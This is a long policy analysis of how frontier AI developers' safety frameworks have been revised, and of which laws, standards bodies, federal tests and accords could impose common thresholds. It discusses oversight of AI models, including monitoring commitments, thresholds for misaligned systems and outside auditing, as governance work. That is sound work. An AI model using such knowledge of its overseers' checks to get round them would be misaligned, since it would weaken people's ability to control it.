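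| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Dropped persuasion and the two lowest risk levels, and allowed release of high-risk models with safeguards |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Required less protection against theft by insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Full rewrite that dropped the promise to pause and the cyberattack category |
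| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Redefined the AI research threshold |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, updated version | Added a lower "tracked" level for some weapons |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Let its oversight trust request outside reviews |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Redefined the AI research threshold again and narrowed staff access to unredacted risk reports |

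At least six of Anthropic's eight revisions changed a threshold, a test or a required safeguard, so they could have altered a decision about a model. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

Anthropic's AI research threshold shows how much a small revision can matter. The threshold is a doubling of progress plausibly caused by automation. Suppose AI models normally improve by 16 points a year on some index, but other sources of progress decline, so that the pace would fall to 8 points without AI tools. If the tools keep it at 16, the pace is double what it would have been without them. Version 3.4 clarifies that this would not cross the threshold, because overall progress has not sped up.

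OpenAI has revised its framework less often, but its 2025 revision was large. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. OpenAI would now release high-risk models with adequate safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It also stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability, although its recent models had reached the medium level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

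OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as setting "stronger requirements" for reducing risks. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but objected that the framework did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI began another rewrite in August 2026 but still used the existing thresholds when it classified Astra on September 1.

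### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (Anthropic), but the February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment.

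Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. It had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other developers and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

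Another reason was that governments had begun to prioritize economic growth and competitiveness, and Anthropic saw little progress on safety at the US federal level.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described a security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

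Competition also affected the decision. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

The new policy keeps two narrower promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly by its AI research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can (Anthropic).

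Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about equally advanced. Anthropic and one competitor have strong safeguards, but the other competitor has weak ones. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not ahead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. In this situation, the original commitment would have burdened Anthropic most and protected the public most directly.

The rewrite also introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, because they saw no reason to expect others to keep such a commitment if Anthropic would not.

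Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and two of its reasons for doing so do not depend on competition. A promise is hard to keep if nobody can measure the threshold that triggers it, or if nobody can build the safeguards it requires. But the critics are right that a company's promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it when rivals get close.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. Anthropic paused these releases without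 issuing a new version of its policy, and it could resume them the same way.

### Did the revisions bring frameworks closer together?

The frameworks became more similar in structure. OpenAI cut its risk levels from four to two in 2025, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards now resemble Anthropic's. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and a separate one for misaligned AI systems in 2026. Google DeepMind's framework also covers both subjects. OpenAI's 2025 version covers the risk that a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company much more extensively than its predecessor did.

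The three companies have also become more alike in a less reassuring way, since each can treat a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to do less. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival has released a similar model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors do, and Google DeepMind also takes rivals' releases into account.

The frameworks increasingly differ in which dangers they cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research under OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its framework.

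The required responses have diverged too. OpenAI still attaches required safeguards to named levels, while Anthropic now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. A regulator could check fairly easily whether a company had installed a required control, but judging whether an argument is strong enough takes expertise, and experts may disagree.

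The documents have become easier to compare, but replacing them with a common standard would be almost as hard as before. The changes do show that companies will copy from one another without a regulator's help, at least when they give up little by doing so.

### Is switching becoming more expensive?

Anterola and colleagues point out that the companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. A common test could require each company to replace some of its software and retrain its staff.

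However, companies already replace their tests often. Anthropic stopped naming tests in its policy in 2024 partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. If a developer already spends $2 million a year on new tests, it can put much of that money toward a common set when the old ones become outdated. A company whose tests lasted ten years would lose much more of its investment by switching.

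Historical comparisons are harder to replace. To decide whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it with the fastest pace it observed without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Switching to a common index would make new results incomparable with old ones unless Anthropic also ran the new tests on its old models.

Anthropic's internal procedures are growing as well. The company now has to prepare risk reports every three to six months, share unredacted copies with at least 200 employees, and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. It also plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats. Under a common standard, staff would need to learn new procedures, but the records would probably still be useful.

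The same is true of many safeguards. Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests about biological weapons because its policy required them. It would probably want the filters under any serious standard, so having built them doesn't make switching much harder.

Reorganizations can also disrupt routines before they become entrenched. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

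The frameworks do not estimate how hard it would be to convert to another company's tests, so it is unclear whether switching is getting harder overall. Internal procedures have grown, which suggests that it might be, but companies still replace tests quickly, so any added difficulty seems manageable so far.

### What the laws require

Rules from outside the companies give stronger evidence of entrenchment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state bills with the EU's rules through June 2026. It finds broad agreement that developers should assess severe risks, reduce them, and publish a safety framework. All four sets of rules below leave the developer to write that framework.

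| Law | What the rules fix | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Topics the framework must cover, including how the developer sets its thresholds | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar topics, with a general deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar topics | Compulsory |
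| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A wider range of risks, and measurable risk tiers | Generally required, with exceptions |

California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, but does not set those thresholds. Developers do not need the state's approval for their frameworks, and they can change them as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a framework or does not follow it.

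New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers brought it closer to California's by removing mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates a state office to oversee large developers, but these companies still write their own frameworks.

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring outside evaluation. An evaluator could expose a weak test or a threshold that the company had applied badly. But the requirement does not create a common threshold, because an evaluator could find that two companies had each followed its own framework correctly even if the frameworks were very different.

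The EU has the strongest powers over what frameworks contain. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to meet these duties, or show compliance in another way. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can ask for more safeguards, restrict a model, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

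The Code lets each signatory define its own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what models can do. For each serious risk, at least one tier must be above the model's current level. If Critical is OpenAI's highest cyber tier, for example, the company would need a higher one for Astra. The Code therefore keeps companies from running out of thresholds, but it doesn't make them all use the same ones.

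These rules do set many numbers. California and New York apply their main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's stricter duties start at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Current state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. None of these figures is a limit on how many practice networks a model may break into, or how much it may help a novice build a weapon, before its developer has to act.

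Enforcing a company's own rules can also discourage companies from writing strict ones. Suppose Northern promises ten attempts at the network test, but its testers run out of time after eight. Southern promises one attempt and runs it. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, Northern's testing has a 57% chance of detecting the danger, while Southern's has a 10% chance. Yet only Northern has broken its own framework and could face a penalty.

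### Why modest bills passed

CSIS finds that modest bills, which mirrored what companies already did, became law, while the strictest proposals failed. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York requires a shutdown capability.

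Proposals to require outside evaluation met similar resistance. California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. The first version of New York's bill also had one, but legislators dropped it after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement, so companies do not always get the rules they prefer.

The laws built on company frameworks, as GovAI notes, but influence ran in both directions. CSIS explains that many of the same companies, academics and campaigners helped shape the American bills and the EU Code between 2023 and 2025. Legislators may have copied existing practice partly because they had few tested alternatives.

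The failure of SB 1047 is weak evidence of lock-in by itself, because Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The repeated removal of outside evaluation is better evidence, because legislators tried to limit the companies' control over their own assessments and gave up after opposition.

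### Two documents at each company

The laws do not name Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the required standard. For legal purposes, Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

This makes the voluntary text easier to change. Anthropic could drop cyberattacks from its voluntary policy even though California's law covers some of them, because it addresses the law's requirements elsewhere. A regulator could likewise tighten the legal document without replacing the whole voluntary policy.

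But separate documents can also make differences between companies easier to tolerate. If regulators accept each company's explanation of how its own practices meet the law, companies have less reason to adopt the same tests.

Private contracts could also entrench a framework. Anthropic has an officer review major contracts for consistency with its policy, which gives the policy some influence over the company's business. But unlike a loan agreement that names US GAAP, these contracts need not mention the policy. Agreements between AI companies and their customers, insurers or lenders are mostly private, so it is unclear how many refer to a framework.

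Financial disclosures may be starting to entrench company safety frameworks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic discussed its AI research threshold in the prospectus for its planned share sale and changed the passage twice in about two weeks. Investors may now pay attention to changes in Anthropic's safety policy, which could make the company more careful about revising it. However, the prospectus does not require Anthropic to keep the threshold.

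### Evaluators and other intermediaries

AI evaluators do not yet appear to depend on one company's framework the way some auditors depend on one accounting standard. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but it also studies other companies and has compared 12 frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute has run the same network test on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer cannot have a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. These conditions make a reviewer less likely to defend the policy to protect its own income.

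This could change as demand for evaluation grows. The Illinois law requires outside evaluators, and Anthropic has begun giving some evaluators access similar to an employee's. An evaluator that spends months learning one company's systems could find it expensive to work with another company. If evaluators instead develop methods that work at several companies, a common standard would be easier to introduce. There is too little evidence to tell which is more likely.

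### Has anyone tried to leave?

None of the three leading developers has publicly described an attempt to replace its framework with a common one.

Anthropic's experience comes closest. It hoped that its first policy would become part of a voluntary industry standard, and this partly happened, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks. It also hoped that its thresholds would prompt companies and governments to act together. That mostly did not happen, and Anthropic withdrew the commitments it thought it could not keep alone.

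In the game from the earlier section, Northern lost by switching before Southern. Anthropic's retreat resembles that outcome, but Anthropic loosened its own policy rather than returning to it after trying a common one. Anthropic also gave technical reasons for the change, so coordination was only part of the problem.

### The text, the tests and the right to set thresholds

A safety framework's text, the company's tools for testing its models, and the company's right to define its own thresholds could each become entrenched without the others.

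The text of the frameworks is their least entrenched part. Anthropic has completely rewritten its policy in less than three years, and OpenAI is replacing its framework again. Neither company needs a regulator's permission to make these changes.

The testing tools may be more entrenched, but there is little evidence for this. Companies have built private tests and records that would take effort to replace. But they replace many tests quickly, and some of the same tests have already been run on models from different companies.

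Companies' right to set their own thresholds appears to be the most entrenched part of the frameworks. It has survived every revision of the three companies' frameworks, and California's law and the EU Code both assume that developers will define their own thresholds or tiers. Governments would have to change several sets of rules to make common thresholds compulsory, probably over the companies' objections.

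This right includes deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met its AI research threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, because the first covers a single model and the second the direction of the company's research.

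In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, an outside evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the forecasts behind the assessment.

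Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it in April and July, and decided in November that the company had met it. Outside review made this decision easier to question, but the decision was still Anthropic's. Meeting the threshold triggers plans for stronger security, more monitoring and closer testing, but does not by itself require Anthropic to stop development.

This argument for entrenchment has limits. The laws are new, and the Illinois legislature has already shown that it can reduce a company's control over evaluation. None of the laws prevents companies from voluntarily agreeing on the same thresholds. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and Amodei now supports legislation on testing and the speed of development. These positions suggest that at least one leading company might accept less discretion if its competitors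 had to do the same.

### Is erosion a greater danger than lock-in?

The revisions can also support the opposite worry, that companies change their frameworks too easily. Anthropic removed its promise to pause as the safeguards for more advanced models became harder to achieve. In May 2025, it also reduced the protection against insiders that one of its security standards required, and it activated that standard the same month. OpenAI went from refusing to release anything above medium risk to considering a critical-risk release if a rival had already made one.

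Companies have also relaxed rules they found hard to follow. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left some basic techniques out of other tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the required safety margin. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The new version of its policy extended the deadline for testing from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with more general requirements.

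Anthropic argued that the shorter deadline had led its staff to test often instead of testing well. That is a reasonable explanation, and better tests every six months could be safer than poor ones every three. But when a company rewrites its own safety rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is improving them or weakening them.

Not every revision weakened a framework. Anthropic added thresholds, risk reports and outside reviews, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Companies can also go beyond their written commitments, as Anthropic did when it paused releases in November. Counting revisions therefore cannot show whether safety improved.

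Safety frameworks can weaken and still be hard to harmonize, because a company can weaken its own threshold quickly, while a regulator may need years to get a common one into law. California's disclosure rule helps the public notice when a company weakens its framework, but it does not stop the company from doing so.

The evidence that companies are weakening their frameworks is currently stronger than the evidence that any company is stuck with its text or tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both removed important limits, while no company has shown that switching costs kept it from adopting a common standard. Because companies have the right to set their own thresholds, a company can move a limit it finds inconvenient and still comply with the law.

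## Who could set a common standard for frontier AI?

Several organizations could write common rules for frontier AI, and several governments could make developers follow them. Accounting standards usually needed both a body to write them and a government to enforce them. The IASB, for example, relied on the European Union to make companies use its standards. The candidates in AI range from groups of developers to the G20, and most can either write rules or enforce them, but not both.

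### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members fund it and write its guidance. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, the forum's aims included advancing safety research, working out best practices for advanced models, and sharing information with lawmakers and academics.

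A forum like this can settle definitions. Its members could agree on what counts as a "novice", or to report how many attempts a model had at a test, without giving up their thresholds. But a developer that ignores the guidance, or never joins, faces no penalty. Three years after the forum began, OpenAI and Google still define their cyber thresholds differently, and Anthropic has none. This is only weak evidence that the forum has failed, because its founders did not list common thresholds among their announced aims.

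### A self-regulator for AI developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. On September 15 OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

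The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. There was no public sign of a launch by early December. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body, tentatively named a standards authority, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It could therefore unify measurement, where companies differ most. Nobody has explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

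FINRA's powers depend on the government. Federal law requires nearly every American brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing that business. The AI companies first wanted a body with federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, as Stan reports. The remaining plan is modeled on FINRA, but companies would have no legal duty to join.

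The difference affects how strict the authority can be. Suppose the authority costs $100 million a year to run, and each of the three founders pays $30 million. If it proposes a rule that would delay one founder's next model, that founder can threaten to leave, which would cut the budget by 30%. A brokerage firm cannot threaten FINRA this way, because it would have to close if it left.

Hassabis wrote that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. His point about computing power is fair, since fifty attempts at the TLO network test, at 100 million tokens each, would use 5 billion tokens for one model on one test.

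Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to letting those companies write them. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because a strict common standard would force it to change its low-scoring framework substantially. But his complaint about who writes the rules does not depend on the quality of Cohere's framework. If the standard's founders required 50 attempts at an expensive test, a small developer would pay as much as Google but have fewer customers to cover the cost.

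Other critics doubt that an industry can police itself. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticized the idea, according to Stan.

### Could cooperation break antitrust law?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Companies do not break American antitrust law just by saying similar things in public, so the subscribers will need evidence that the companies coordinated.

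The legal risk probably depends on which layer of their frameworks the companies try to unify. If Northern and Southern agree to test every model ten times, each can still release whatever it likes, and customers learn more about both products. If they agree that neither will release a model for six months, customers have fewer products to choose from, which is the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent. Common definitions and tests should therefore be fairly safe legally. Common rules on when to halt are legally riskier, although they would limit the danger from AI most directly.

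Government supervision can reduce this risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers without telling the dealers why. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust claim because the SEC supervised them. An AI authority that excluded a developer or limited releases without government supervision would look more like the exchange in *Silver*.

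The Associated Press reported that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for common tests, but companies that wanted to agree on a halt would have more reason to seek a waiver.

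### A secret federal test

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a federal test of AI models' cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the steps. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of benchmarks. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides it has crossed a classified threshold. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access to the model before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

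Thirty days is a long time in this industry, and longer than OpenAI took to release Astra after its first warning.

The order gives the government a common measure and threshold for one danger, and taxpayers pay for both. But companies are not allowed to read the standard, so they cannot copy it. Suppose the NSA tells Northern that its model is covered and Southern that its model is not. Neither company learns how many attempts the testers allowed or how close its model came to the threshold, so neither can use the result to make its own tests match the standard.

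One reason to keep tests secret is that a published test can end up in a model's training data, which was OpenAI's worry about ExploitBench. Another is that details of a cyber test could help attackers. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government could still publish the threshold and classify only the methods. Export controls on encryption have worked this way for decades. A company can look up the key length that brings its product under the rules, even though the government's assessment methods remain classified.

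For AI, the closest published equivalent is the amount of computing used in training. A developer knows this figure in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger. De Mooy points out that more efficient methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, and that further training can add dangerous skills to a finished model with little extra computing. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations would stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ however capable the model became. De Mooy therefore wants the figure used only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

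The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as the SEC does with FASB's standards.

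A developer can legally refuse to take part. The order rules out compulsory licensing, and De Mooy notes that an executive order cannot create new duties without support from an act of Congress. But refusing could still hurt the developer. During the summer, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organizations received early access to advanced models under criteria the government has not published. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because they expect resistance to be worse for them.

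This force is real but hard to predict. A company that knew which test result would lead to a shutdown could change its product or safeguards in time, but one that has to guess may put more effort into its relations with officials.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House also calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

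*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behavior, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will also check it. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

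These commitments unify parts of internal governance, such as board committees, but they do not define a dangerous result or specify what a company must do about one. That may be why people with very different views of the risk could sign. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had said two weeks earlier that warnings about the end of humanity were "not grounded on science", while Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

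The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so a common text could come later. Six of the 12 companies in METR's survey signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, and neither did any Chinese developer.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

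An earlier agreement suggests that such a stopgap can last for years. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary commitments by AI companies, including testing for biological and cyber risks. The companies meant to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, the main federal response to these risks was another voluntary agreement.

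The new accord does have an organization to follow it up, a White House task force that adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the task force and the six companies agreed to on December 3. (SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns.) By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

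According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Because the standards are internal, Northern could set its minimum at ten attempts and Southern at one, and both would meet the January deadline.

The deadlines also lack the penalty that made a deadline work in the two-company game. A company that misses January 31 would face some embarrassment and might displease the White House. Given the shutdown of Anthropic's models in the summer, companies may worry more about displeasing the White House than about the text of the accord.

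Outside auditors could strengthen the accord, but it does not specify who may serve as one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might review controls it helped design, or agree to exclude the most serious risks and then issue a favorable report. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from strict rules on who can perform them. The warning is still sound, because the accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditor with no common test of independence.

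Listed companies also pay their auditors, but those auditors must follow common rules on independence and check the accounts against a common standard. An AI auditor under the accord would mainly check whether a company's own controls work. The Standards Authority could partly fill this gap by certifying auditors, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a say in who was fit to audit them.

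The AICPA, the accountants' institute whose committees wrote early American accounting rules, has joined with the company AIUC to combine the institute's standard review of security controls with technical tests of AI agents. Testers repeat the tests every quarter, according to Desai. This could give auditors a shared method, but the accord's signatories do not have to use it.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

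The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could publish a common way to test models. It was formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the new name follows Trump's order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The government funds the center, so it does not need developers' money, but it has no power to stop a release.

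A public testing center is most useful if outsiders can read its results and trust them. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its model assessments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Closer contact with the White House could help the center's warnings reach people who can act on them. But Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risk as hoaxes, so a tester who finds a serious danger might feel pressure to play it down. If the center published its methods and results, other experts could check whether testers had played down a danger, and developers and foreign governments wouldn't have to take the center's independence on trust.

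### An act of Congress

Unlike these bodies, Congress could name a standard-setter, require every large developer to follow its standard, and give an agency the power to punish those that refuse. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 did much of this for accounting.

The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for advanced systems, using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, according to De Mooy. Federal officials could later add common methods to the compulsory audits and security tests. Incident reports would help show whether existing tests had missed something, but they would not make companies' tests more alike.

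Neither route looked quick in the autumn of 2026. Duball reported that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. A law that named particular tests could also become obsolete, which is a good reason to write the duty into law and leave the tests to a body that can revise them.

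### International and European standards

ISO, the international standards organization, has members from most countries, including China, so it could reach developers that no American body covers. Member subscriptions and sales of standards fund its work, and experts from companies, universities and governments write the texts. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. An organization can be certified for having suitable procedures, but the standard does not set a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has to stop.

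ISO standards are voluntary unless a government or a customer demands them. They also take years to write, and their five-year review cycle suits definitions and management procedures better than cyber tests, which a new model can make useless within months.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have a stronger link to the law. The European Commission can ask them for a standard that spells out duties in an EU law. Once the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet those duties. A company may choose another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

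The EU's AI Act allows for a common standard for the most powerful models. Until a European standard is available, developers can rely on the voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. The standard could replace each company's own risk tiers with common measures and minimum thresholds, and the EU could fine a developer that neither followed it nor found an adequate alternative.

Europe has not yet used this power for frontier models. The Commission's first request to the standards bodies, in 2023, concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as software that helps employers choose staff. Writing standards also relies heavily on experts whose employers pay for their time, which gives large companies an advantage. A European standard would bind developers only in Europe, although a company might find it cheaper to test every model to that standard than to keep two sets of tests.

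### Joint tests by national institutes

National AI institutes can work on measurement without waiting for a treaty. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They found that seemingly small differences in method and in how the testers hosted the model could affect the results.

Everyone was testing the same model, so the finding is useful evidence that a standard has to be worded in great detail. Two institutes could both promise to "test for cyber risk" and get different results because they used different computer setups. If they use the same setup and still get different results, the cause is easier to find. Joint tests can therefore show whether a common protocol works before anyone makes it compulsory.

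Governments pay for this work, and developers can usually refuse access to unreleased models. An institute can test a public model without permission, but only after the developer has decided to release it.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On September 22, 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and the next day at the UN Security Council, Altman called for national and international standards, according to Stan. Britain has since announced that it will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

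The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could cover the governments of almost all leading developers. But G20 agreements do not bind members, and countries with such different policies may agree only on broad principles. The G20 called for global accounting standards from 2008 onward, but the SEC did not adopt IFRS for American companies.

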